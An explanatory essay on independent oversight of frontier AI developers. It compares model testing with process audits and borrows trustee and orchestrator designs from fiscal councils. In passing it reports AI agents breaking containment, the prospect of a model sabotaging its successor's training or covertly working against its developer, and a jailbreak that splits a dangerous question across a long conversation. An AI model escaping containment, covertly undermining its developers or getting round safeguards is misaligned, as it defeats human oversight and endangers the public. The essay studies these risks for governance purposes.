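# Independent oversight of frontier AI developers: testing models or auditing safety processes

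## What there is to oversee at a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. Some of these abilities would also help someone plan a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developers currently do most of the work of finding out how dangerous their models are, and they decide what to do about the dangers while competing to release first. Independent oversight means that someone outside the company checks their work.

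It is less clear what that somebody should check. At the end of September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document on AI safety. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator, as most people in the field use the word, runs tests on a model, while an auditor examines a company's records and practices to judge whether it manages its risks properly. An oversight body could build itself around either job, and knowing what goes on inside a developer helps show what would follow from each choice.

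### From training to release

A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, until the model reproduces the patterns in the data. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

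Things can go wrong before the public gets access to a model. A model in training or under test may already be running code and using tools, and its containment can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI treats that as a goal to work towards, because nobody yet knows how to make such arguments as rigorous for AI models as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

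Next, the developer's own staff start using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says this stage usually lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. For GPT-4, in 2022 and 2023, this stage lasted about six months at OpenAI.

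Internal use creates its own risks, because a model inside the company often has access to the training infrastructure, the company's code, and sometimes the safety tests themselves, none of which customers' copies can reach. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model might act on its own initiative, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor, or that an employee might misuse or steal it.

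Outsiders see very little of internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) attributes the difficulty of governing it to this lack of visibility. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to describe their plans for managing the risks of internal use and to follow them. Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for these plans.

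Before release, a developer tests the model, fixes problems and tests it again, and then someone decides whether to release it. The decision is rarely a plain yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the main options as releasing the model gradually, restricting it to certain users, or keeping it on the developer's own servers and letting people query it there. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to only a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The least restrictive option is to publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the model and anyone with the skill can strip out its safeguards.

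The product also keeps changing after release. The developer may connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter, rewrite the instructions the model receives with every request, or send some users' questions to a different model. These changes can alter the risk considerably even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate finding about a system may become misleading within days or weeks.

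### The model, the safeguards and the organization

An outsider assessing safety at a frontier AI developer can examine the model, the safeguards, and the organization. Examining the model means finding out what it can do and how it tends to behave without precise instructions. The safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, including training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the weights from theft. Examining the organization means looking at how it makes decisions, including its deadlines, its reporting lines, and how it usually responds when an employee objects to a launch.

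A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. A company may test its flagship product carefully but never examine a riskier variant that its own researchers use every day. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases like these, where an examiner judges one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis and also examine its computing hardware, since an unannounced major training run could account for much of the risk.

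Developers tie the three objects together in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the developer tests for, which results count as dangerous and how it responds to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under a typical framework, the developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

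OpenAI went through the first stage in public in 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its framework. This meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules then required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can change those rules. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the same threshold. A developer may have excellent reasons to revise its framework when the facts change, but outsiders still need to know whether it met its standard or changed it.

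Suppose the safety framework of a fictional developer, Larkfield, requires that any model able to help novices with dangerous biology be released only behind safeguards that reliably refuse such requests. Larkfield's testers cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice, so the rule applies. Several real developers added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. Engineers train the model to refuse and put a filter in front of it, then send several hundred dangerous requests. The system refuses all but a handful. A release committee decides that this counts as "reliably" and approves the launch. Six weeks later, teachers complain that the product will not answer ordinary school biology questions, and a product team loosens the filter.

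Overseers can examine Larkfield's model to see whether it can help a novice, and its safeguards to see whether the system refuses reliably. They also have to examine Larkfield as an organization, because querying the model won't show who decided what "reliably" means or whether the product team had to consult anyone before changing the filter.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the terms for outside checks loosely, so this section follows the definitions given by Brundage and colleagues. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organizations that run them. An example is finding out how often Larkfield's system complies with dangerous requests. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as Larkfield's statement that its system refused all but a handful of those requests.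 An assessment consists of evaluation, verification or both.

An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims, because a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" will pass any check of its claims.

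These definitions are broad enough that a company can be evaluated and an audit can include a great deal of hands-on testing. Two narrower terms better distinguish the designs for an overseer. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Typically the tester gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyzes its responses. A process audit is an outside check of whether a developer's risk management is adequate and whether people follow it in practice. Someone conducting a process audit at Larkfield would read the release committee's minutes, interview the engineers, and ask to see the approval for the change to the filter.

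### Checking the developer's work or starting afresh

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has drawn a related line among the assessments that outsiders already carry out. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates confirmatory assessments, which check how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions hold up, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods to the same safety claims. (Outsiders may also simply lend a developer expertise or extra hands. That is useful, but it is hardly oversight.)

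An assessor could confirm Larkfield's claim in several ways. In replication testing, the assessor sends the same several hundred requests to the same version of the system and counts the refusals again. This can catch a bug in the scoring, but it takes time and computing power, and a model does not always give the same answer twice. In a methodology review, the assessor considers whether the tests measure the right thing, without rerunning them. If every request on Larkfield's list was blunt, the results reveal little about how the system responds to a person who knows how to disguise what they want. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from the results to the decision. Here, the assessor would ask whether refusing "all but a handful of several hundred" requests justifies the word "reliably", given that a patient user can keep trying.

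In a robustness assessment, the outsiders set Larkfield's list aside. They may design their own test of whether the model helps novices, or they may attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, by rewording requests or persisting over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, itself an association of developers, admits that such attacks often show that safety training has only a shallow effect and leaves the harmful capability in place. Robustness work also has weaknesses. Outside methods vary in quality, few people know both testing and the subject, and even an expert team can miss an attack that someone else finds a week after launch.

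Neither approach would catch the loosened filter if carried out only once, before release. The holistic review comes closest because it examines the conditions under which a safety claim holds, but it relies on documents describing how the safeguards are meant to work. An overseer would have to test again after the change or examine how Larkfield controls such changes.

Developers already combine the two approaches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to its internal systems in November 2026. OpenAI asked Transluce to do confirmatory work, looking for gaps in the company's own evaluations of how its models behave after training. Apollo Research, by contrast, was to help determine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

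The Forum's distinction is the technical version of the choice an independent overseer faces, but it covers methods and not authority. An outside team can use entirely its own methods and then hand its findings to a developer that is free to ignore them. Confirmatory assessment stays close to the developer's evidence and argument, whereas a process audit also examines the committee, the deadlines and the product team. To describe an overseer, we also need to specify who judges the results and what effect that judgment can have. Two names for the resulting designs come from Tobias Tesche's 2019 work on fiscal councils, the independent bodies that assess government budgets. Whether they suit AI developers is debatable.

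Under the trustee model, an independent body examines outcomes itself and judges them. At Larkfield, it would test the model and its safeguards. In the strong form, its judgment binds the developer, so the body could stop Larkfield's release.

Under the orchestrator model, the body works indirectly, through the developer's own processes and through auditors, legislators or the public. It would check whether Larkfield manages its risks adequately and follows its framework, but Larkfield would still test the model and decide whether to release it.

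## Trustee and orchestrator: from public budgets to AI

Economists proposed fiscal councils because governments tend to borrow too much, a tendency Calmfors and Wren-Lewis (2011) call deficit bias. In *What should fiscal councils do?*, they describe how government debt in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from around 40 percent of annual economic output in the mid-1970s to about 75 percent in the mid-1990s. A recession can justify some borrowing, but they see no run of bad luck that would justify so large a rise across the whole group.

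Numerical rules did not solve this problem. The European Union's stability pact of 1997 limited annual deficits to 3 percent of output and required countries with debts above 60 percent to bring them down. Even before the financial crisis of 2008, countries broke at least one of these limits in 44 of 177 cases. Part of the trouble, according to Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, is that a rule simple enough to check is often bad policy, because it may require sharp tax rises or spending cuts just after an economic shock. A rule that allows for shocks is so complicated that outsiders struggle to tell whether the government followed it. An independent council could monitor a complicated rule, or judge when a government had good reason to depart from a simple one.

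That leaves open how much power the council should have. Tesche's answer is that it depends on why the government borrows too much.

### Two causes of deficits, two kinds of council

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments persistently run larger deficits than the public interest calls for.
2. An independent council can correct this if its powers suit the cause.
3. One possible cause is the common-pool problem, in which each party keeps the gains of its choices and shares the costs with everyone. In that case the council should control fiscal instruments itself, as a trustee.
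4. Another possible cause is that voters cannot see the true state of the finances. In that case a council without such control can inform them through parliament, the media and rating agencies (firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay). This council is an orchestrator.

To see how the common-pool problem works, suppose ten ministers each want a project that costs taxpayers 100 million and is worth 30 million to the minister's own voters. Every project wastes 70 million. But if each minister's voters pay a tenth of all taxes, they pay only 10 million towards their own project and come out 20 million ahead. So all ten ministers push for their projects, and each group of voters ends up with 30 million in benefits and a tax bill of 100 million. With *n* equal groups, a minister gains from any project worth more to the group than 1/*n* of its cost, whereas the country gains only if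 the benefits exceed the whole cost. Borrowing strengthens the temptation, because some of the people who will pay are too young to vote.

Tesche's trustee would take part of the choice away from the ministers. It might set the year's total deficit and leave them to argue over how to spend the money. Publishing the arithmetic would not be enough, because each minister in the example already understands it and still gains by asking for money.

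Real budgets fit the common-pool explanation fairly well. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis cite research finding that more fragmented coalition governments ran larger deficits. Yet Britain seems to have had a deficit bias too, even with a single party in office and an unusually powerful finance minister, Gordon Brown, so the common pool can't be the only cause.

The remedy is different if ministers overspend because voters don't notice. A government may move a debt off its books, or persuade people that a tax cut will pay for itself. In this case, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis agree with Tesche's reasoning. If voters would punish the government once they understood its finances, a council should help them understand and leave the decisions to elected politicians.

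Their view of the common-pool problem fits his argument less well. They think a council with no formal power could still reduce overspending, because its recommendations would strengthen the finance minister in negotiations with colleagues. Parties in a divided coalition could also write those recommendations into their agreement. *Why is there increasing interest in Fiscal Councils* likewise describes a council as a coordination device. By contrast, Krogstrup and Wyplosz built a mathematical model of the problem in *A Common Pool Theory of Deficit Bias Correction*. In their model, delegating decisions and setting a well-chosen ceiling on the deficit together give the best result for society, generally even if the ceiling is not credible.

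The disagreement is about whether ministers will keep a bargain they all know is good for them. If they will, someone they respect only needs to propose it. If each would rather spend freely while the others save, someone has to enforce it.

Tesche's list of two causes is also incomplete. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis discuss six, including impatience and a party's temptation to run up debts that will constrain its successor. Their reason for delegating actual decisions is the possibility that today's voters are knowingly passing the cost to children and the unborn. Better information would not help in that case, because the voters already know what the government is doing and approve of it.

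### Where the two words come from

"Trustee" comes from research on delegation. In the standard picture, a legislature (the principal) hands a task to a specialized body (the agent), which has more time or expertise but may start to pursue aims of its own. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define the agent's freedom as a "zone of discretion":

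*zone of discretion = powers granted to the agent − means the principal keeps to constrain or reverse its decisions*

An agency that can make rules has a small zone if ministers can veto each rule, and a large one if they can't.

A trustee's zone of discretion is close to unlimited. *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone, 2001) compares independent public bodies with fiduciaries, who manage something on another's behalf. As Thatcher and Stone Sweet explain Majone's model, principals who have trouble keeping their promises transfer broad authority to a trustee more or less permanently, and the trustee may end up governing the principals. The EU's Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the EU's founding treaty, because its rulings bind the member states that created it. It is closer to an agent when it interprets an ordinary regulation, because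 EU legislators can then rewrite the regulation.

Gilardi (2007) explains in *Same, But Different* that giving power to somebody else makes a promise believable because you can't control them. A government tempted to let inflation rise before an election gains credibility from a central bank only if the bank does not feel the same temptation and the government cannot influence its decisions.

The term "orchestrator" has a different origin. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as mobilizing an intermediary on a voluntary basis to pursue a shared goal. An orchestrator lacks the authority or power to give orders, so it looks for others who already have similar goals and helps them with money, guidance or public endorsement. If they lose interest, it can withdraw its support but can't compel them.

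Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways. A principal picks agents for their ability, but able agents may slack. From the 1980s onwards, for example, many towns hired private companies to run their water supply, and the companies neglected maintenance. An orchestrator picks intermediaries for their goals and risks choosing willing ones who are no good at the job. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo supported multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation but had little influence in a divided society.

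Tesche applies these ideas to bodies that monitor public finances. *The Troika is Dead, Long Live the Domestic Troikas?* (Tesche, 2019) describes how the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund each ranked national fiscal councils by whether they resembled an agent, a trustee or an orchestrator. In *The European Fiscal Board* (Tesche, 2021), the orchestrator is a board of experts that advises the Commission on the EU's budget rules. The board cannot make or enforce rules, so it has to persuade national fiscal councils to work with it. Some councils worried that cooperating would compromise their independence.

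But a body can be both a trustee and an orchestrator. "Trustee" describes its relationship with those who gave it power, and "orchestrator" describes how it gets others to act. A council could be both if a legislature gave it permanent independence and it used that independence only to inform the press. Abbott and colleagues themselves describe the trusteeship of central banks and constitutional courts as a mixture, in which governments exercise hard control at the start and can only nudge afterwards.

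### Why anyone would accept the council's judgment

An unelected body that overrules or embarrasses an elected government needs some source of legitimacy. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes three kinds. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part, as in an election. Output legitimacy comes from good results for the people. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process in between, including how open and accountable it is and whether the people affected are involved.

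A trustee depends mainly on output legitimacy: people tolerate its power because it does the job better than politicians would. An orchestrator leaves the decisions to others and can claim less credit for results, so it depends more on throughput legitimacy, which it earns by showing its methods and hearing objections. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace input or output legitimacy. A council that is fully open but has no effect on deficits will eventually struggle to justify its existence.

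Good results don't end the objections to a trustee either. Thatcher (2022), in *Reversing delegation*, points out that independent bodies' decisions make some people richer and others poorer, so they are not merely technical, and that such bodies have met with a political backlash. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis draw on earlier work by Alesina and Tabellini to argue that delegating decisions requires wide agreement about the goal. Because economists disagree about how much debt a government should have, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis think elected politicians should keep control of it. They conclude overall that fiscal councils should advise and not decide.

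Whether delegation or orchestration looks more democratic depends on what one expects from democracy. Abbott and colleagues note that delegation keeps a chain of responsibility back to the voters, at least on paper, whereas an orchestrator's intermediaries may not answer to anyone elected. Orchestration has the advantage for someone who worries more about any one body having too much power, because everyone involved needs someone else's cooperation.

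### Carrying the argument over to AI developers

Tesche wrote about public budgets, and his argument applies to frontier AI only if developers have problems like those that make governments overspend.

Competition between developers resembles the common-pool problem. Suppose a developer gains *G* by releasing a model a month early, and the expected harm to everyone is *H*. If it bears only a share *s* of that harm, a self-interested developer will release early whenever *G* > *sH*. Society would be better off if it waited whenever *H* is larger than *B*, the total benefit of the early release to everyone. For example, if *G* is $50 million, *B* is $80 million, *H* is $200 million, and the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it expects to gain $50 million and lose $20 million. It therefore releases early, at an expected net loss to society of $120 million.

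The problem gets worse when a rival is about to launch, because waiting then means losing customers, which raises *G*. *B* hardly changes, because developers mostly win customers from each other. Each developer may sincerely prefer a slower industry but still see no point in slowing down alone.

The ministers in the earlier example harm only one another's voters, so all ten groups would be better off with an agreement to drop all the projects. AI developers may harm one another too, for example if an accident at one company turns the public against all of them. But much of the harm from a risky release would fall on people who have no stake in any developer and no part in any negotiation, as when a factory pollutes a river. An agreement among developers would probably protect only the developers' interests, which strengthens the case for an outside body with some authority.

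That body would also need to cover every developer in the pool. A fiscal trustee can set one spending total for all ministries, but an AI trustee in one country might be able to hold back only three developers out of five, leaving the other two with even more to gain from speed. Krogstrup and Wyplosz model a similar problem, in which part of the damage from one country's deficits falls on other countries.

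Tesche's second cause is information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts that another needs to judge or control it. Developers know which tests they ran and which they skipped, what their most capable internal models can do, and how confident their staff are. Outsiders see very little of this, especially before release.

Both causes are present, so matching the council to the cause no longer points to a single design. The two problems also interact. A published warning may not restrain a developer that already knew about the danger and fears its rivals more than bad publicity. A trustee with full power to block a release needs to know what it is blocking to use that power sensibly.

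Majone's original reason for having trustees may justify one here better than the common-pool problem does. A safety framework is a promise the developer makes before it is tempted to break it. When a valuable model approaches a threshold, the developer has to honor a rule that it can also rewrite, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026. The new rule might be better, but the company that stands to profit from the change is a poor judge of that. An outside body could judge whether departing from the old rule was justified, much as Calmfors and Wren-Lewis suggest for simple fiscal rules, without taking over every release decision.

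People might not accept an AI trustee's judgment, because they can see the products it delays but not the disasters it prevents. They also agree that a chatbot should not help anyone build a biological weapon, but disagree about how small the chance of that should be and how much usefulness to give up to reduce it. By the reasoning of Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, this disagreement is a reason not to give the decision to unelected experts. It is at least as strong a reason not to leave the decision to the developer, who is also unelected.

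### Larkfield's release before each body

Larkfield, the fictional developer, launched its model after a committee decided that the safeguards "reliably" refused dangerous biology requests. A product team later loosened the filter because teachers had complained.

Suppose Larkfield had needed approval from a trustee in the strong form. The trustee's biologists test the model without its filter and find that it would help a novice. Other staff attack the complete system for two weeks and find that it gives dangerous answers if a user splits a question across a long conversation, an attack Larkfield had never tried. The trustee decides that the system does not refuse reliably and forbids the launch. Larkfield builds a monitor for long conversations, passes the next test and releases its product a month late.

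The trustee may still miss changes made after approval. If it approved "the model", the product team can loosen the filter without telling anyone. To prevent that, the trustee would have to approve one exact configuration and require Larkfield to ask again before changing it. The trustee would then receive many requests about small changes, most of them harmless, and would have to decide which ones need another test.

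Suppose Larkfield had faced an orchestrator instead. Its auditors read the committee's minutes and interview the product team, but do not question the model. They discover from the minutes that nobody had decided what "reliably" meant until the results came in, and from the interviews that the product team can change the filter without consulting the safety staff. The orchestrator recommends that Larkfield set its passing score before the next test and require approval for changes to the filter. It publishes its findings and sends them to the legislature, and Larkfield must comply or explain in public why it won't.

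Larkfield accepts the recommendation about the filter, which is easy for it to follow. When the teachers complain, the safety staff review the proposed change and find a way to allow school biology without weakening the rest of the filter. But Larkfield insists that its committee used sound judgment about the word "reliably". It launches on schedule, and the flaw reaches the public because nobody has tried the long conversation.

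In this story the trustee finds a fault in the system, and the orchestrator finds one in the company. Either could easily have done worse. The trustee's attackers might have overlooked the long conversation, and Larkfield might have written an excellent approval procedure and then ignored it.

### Three questions behind the two names

The two bodies that dealt with Larkfield differed in what they examined, what they could do about it, and who did the work. The trustee examined results, had the power to decide, and used its own staff. The orchestrator examined processes with its own auditors, could only publish its findings, and relied on others to put pressure on Larkfield. These choices are independent of each other, so the orchestrator could just as well have left the audit to private firms.

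The table below gives a possible body for each combination. None of them is a description of an existing institution.

| What is examined, and by whom | The body may decide | The body may only publish |
|---|---|---|
| Results, by the body itself | A licensing agency with its own testers that can block a release | A public laboratory that tests models and reports what it finds |
| Results, by intermediaries | A regulator that approves or refuses a release on the strength of tests by licensed laboratories | An office that writes a common test, has outside laboratories run it and publishes the scores |
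| Processes, by the body itself | An inspectorate that reads internal records and can suspend work until a developer fixes its controls | A watchdog that audits developers and reports to the legislature |
| Processes, by intermediaries | A regulator that requires a satisfactory report from a licensed auditor before a release | An office that recognizes competent audit firms and publishes their conclusions |

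The licensing agency is the trustee in its strong form, and the office that publishes auditors' conclusions is the most thorough orchestrator. The other six combine features of both. For example, the public laboratory tests models itself but can't order anyone to do anything. The inspectorate never runs a test but has the binding power usually associated with a trustee.

Tesche's argument helps mostly with choosing whether an oversight body should make decisions or publish findings. Publication alone is unlikely to stop developers who would take the same risks with everyone watching, but it might stop those who take risks because nobody is watching. Neither explanation settles whether the body should examine a model or a committee's minutes, which depends on where the danger comes from and what each kind of examination can reveal.

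A public body that works through intermediaries, such as audit firms, doesn't have to hire a large technical staff, but the intermediaries have to be competent. Otherwise orchestration becomes what Abbott and colleagues call "whitewashing", a show of governance with nothing behind it. This would happen if an audit firm shared the overseer's concern for safety but couldn't follow the developer's technical arguments. Competent intermediaries also create problems. In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that they are harder to control, because whoever relies on them can't easily do without them, and that tight control stops them from using their competence.

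The developer itself is a special case, because an overseer that relies on a company's own safety team is asking the company to help restrain itself. Abbott and colleagues give the historical example of early modern states that left tax collection to unpaid local notables, who did not tax themselves effectively. They expect orchestration to fail when intermediaries would have to risk large losses on somebody else's behalf. A safety team may be glad to improve the company's documentation with an overseer's encouragement, but it would probably be much less willing to stop a launch on which the company's next round of investment depends.

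Under Abbott and colleagues' definition, an orchestrator's intermediaries must take part voluntarily. If the law forces a developer to hire an auditor and lets the regulator withdraw the auditor's license, the arrangement is closer to ordinary delegation, even though the public body works indirectly. In the AI version used here, "orchestrator" covers indirect oversight with or without compulsion.

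### Where the comparison gives way

Fiscal councils owe much to an analogy with independent central banks, whose success with inflation many economists hoped to repeat with budgets. In *Comparing the delegation of monetary and fiscal policy*, Wren-Lewis (2011) warned that simple comparisons between monetary and fiscal policy could mislead. AI differs from public budgets more than budgets differ from monetary policy, so the warning applies even more to comparisons between fiscal councils and AI oversight.

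One difficulty is that a fiscal orchestrator's work resembles testing more than auditing. Tesche's orchestrator deals with voters' ignorance by producing its own forecasts of the economy and the budget, which anyone can compare with the government's claims. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing a model independently and publishing the results. Auditing a developer's processes would be more like checking whether the finance ministry followed its own forecasting manual. A fiscal orchestrator therefore belongs in the table with the public laboratory, far from the office that publishes auditors' reports.

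Calmfors and Wren-Lewis say a fiscal council has to choose whether to make its own forecast or only evaluate the government's. Similarly, an outside assessor can attack Larkfield's safeguards with new methods or check the tests that Larkfield already ran. They add that if the problem is official optimism about growth, a government could hand over just the forecasting to an independent agency and keep the budget decisions. The AI equivalent would be an independent body that runs the decisive safety tests while the developer still decides whether to release the model. The developer could then no longer choose flattering tests, but it could still release the model despite a bad result.

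Process audits more closely resemble the work of a fiscal council that analyzes the facts and also judges policy against the government's own objectives. Calmfors expects such a council to have more influence than one that only analyzes the facts. An auditor who holds a developer to its own safety framework plays a similar role. The developer can hardly object that the standard was imposed from outside, but it may respond by making its next framework vaguer.

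A more serious problem for the analogy is that an AI overseer starts out without the information it needs. In Tesche's case, the public lacks information and the fiscal council supplies it. An AI overseer needs the developer to let it use the model, show it internal records and disclose that a riskier version exists. Fiscal councils can face limits too, and Tesche notes that the Commission could restrict the European Fiscal Board's access to information. But a fiscal council usually has published budgets and economic statistics to work from, while an AI overseer without access may not even know that a new model exists.

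Poor information is a problem for both designs. Abbott and colleagues observe that delegation fails if nobody can monitor the agent's performance, and that orchestration fails if nobody can tell which intermediaries have the right goals. An AI trustee with poor information may approve a dangerous system. An AI orchestrator with poor information may publish a reassuring report about a company that showed it only its best-run department. So an orchestrator also needs legal powers, at least where developers are unwilling to cooperate. It might not need the power to stop a release, but it would need a right of access to the information it reports on.

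Timing also matters more in AI. A fiscal council can criticize last year's deficit and hope for a better budget next year, although Tesche notes that the Commission can easily dismiss criticism made in hindsight. Once an AI model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so criticism may come too late to help. An orchestrator would need to publish its findings before a release, or during internal use, to have much effect on such risks. Governments also report their deficits in money, but there is no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, so an AI trustee must develop a way to measure this before it can judge it.

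Finally, a fiscal council watches an elected government. The most direct attempt to copy Britain's fiscal watchdog for AI came in June 2025, when the think tank Policy Exchange published *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, a report by its fellow Ed de Minckwitz that called on Britain to reorganize its institutions for advanced AI. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the report proposed an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the Office for Budget Responsibility, advising public bodies and auditing how well prepared the government was. Like a fiscal council, it would watch ministers and civil servants, not AI developers.

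In one respect, the trustee model suits AI developers better than it suits governments. The strongest democratic objection to a fiscal trustee is that it takes decisions about taxes and spending away from the people voters chose to make them. Voters did not choose Larkfield's directors, and a legislature is entitled to limit what companies do.

The orchestrator model is weaker when applied to AI companies than to public budgets. A fiscal council can leave the decision to others because voters may eventually remove a government that mismanages the budget. Voters can't remove Larkfield's board. Its customers can leave, but they may be happy with a product whose dangers fall on other people, and investors may even prefer speed. An orchestrator would have to find people who both care about its findings and have some power over the company. These might be insurers that would pay for the damage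 or legislators who can threaten new rules.

Moving from public budgets to AI also changes what a trustee is. Majone's trustee can bind the people who gave it power, which helps them keep their promises. A regulator that can stop Larkfield's launch binds Larkfield, but the legislature that created the regulator may still be free to overrule it. The legislature may want to do so if Larkfield promises jobs or an advantage over a foreign competitor. To create a trustee in Majone's sense, the legislature would have to bind itself as well as Larkfield.

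## The case for testing models and judging the results

Most people care whether Larkfield's model will help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, not how the company runs its release committee. The most direct way to find out is to try to make the model do it. Supporters of the trustee model see reviewing paperwork as a poor substitute. A developer can write a careful safety framework, follow every step and still release a dangerous model, because its tests missed an attack nobody at the company had thought of. An auditor who compares the records with the framework will find no violations.

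A body that runs its own tests also has less need to trust the developer. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* for "independent testing that doesn't rely on company assurances alone". She points to medicine, where companies must put new drugs through clinical trials under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Like a trustee, the FDA can refuse a drug, but drug companies generally run the trials themselves and the FDA judges the data. An AI overseer with its own laboratory would go further than the FDA by running the tests itself.

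There are also dangers that only the developer can remove. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, gives the example of a model that is easy to manipulate. A regulator can ask a few frontier developers to fix this once, or ask thousands of businesses that build on their models and have neither the expertise nor the access to do it. Testers can check this requirement directly by trying to manipulate the model.

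### Setting the result and leaving the method open

Performance-based regulation specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a car safety rule might limit the force on a dummy's chest in a crash at a given speed. The manufacturer could meet that limit with a stiffer frame, a better airbag or a method the regulator hadn't considered. A rule requiring seat belts in every car would instead prescribe the method. Management-based regulation, the usual basis for a process audit, would require the manufacturer to write a crash-safety plan and follow it.

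This freedom matters for AI because methods change fast. A law that required a particular kind of filter might be obsolete before it took effect. Suppose the law instead requires that Larkfield's product bring a novice no closer to a biological weapon than a search engine would. Larkfield could then train the model to refuse, filter its answers, leave the dangerous material out of the training data or sell the full version only to vetted laboratories. A small developer that finds a cheap method gets the same credit as a large one with a large safety department.

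Judging results is difficult because someone has to define the result precisely enough to measure it. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts government crash tests with AI, which has no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Testers also can't safely measure biological risk by letting a novice build the weapon, so they have to measure a proxy. Anthropic's framework (June 2026) comes close to a results standard. It would let a government agency act if an assessment found that a developer's models, with their safeguards running, "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm", though someone would still have to decide what counts as significant.

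### A test from access to consequence

Suppose Larkfield has built a successor to its first model, and a public body with legal powers tests the successor before release. Both Larkfield and the public body are fictional.

The testing body first needs more access than a customer's login provides. Its testers need the exact configuration that Larkfield plans to sell, a second version without refusal training or filters, and enough computing power for thousands of attempts. They also need privacy, because if Larkfield can read what they type, it can patch the particular weaknesses they find and pass without making the product much safer. To check that Larkfield doesn't swap the model afterwards, the body records a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does.

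Next, the testers start from a harm and work backwards to choose their tests. To find out whether the model would help a novice with dangerous biology, they recruit two groups of untrained volunteers and give both the same harmless planning tasks, which require similar skills. One group can use the model and the web, while the other can use only the web. Experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. This takes weeks, so the body also keeps a secret bank of questions that a program can score in hours. The body sets the passing score before anyone sees a result, which Larkfield's own committee had failed to do.

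A public body has an advantage at this stage. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, points out that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. Government testers may therefore know which advice would really help someone build a weapon.

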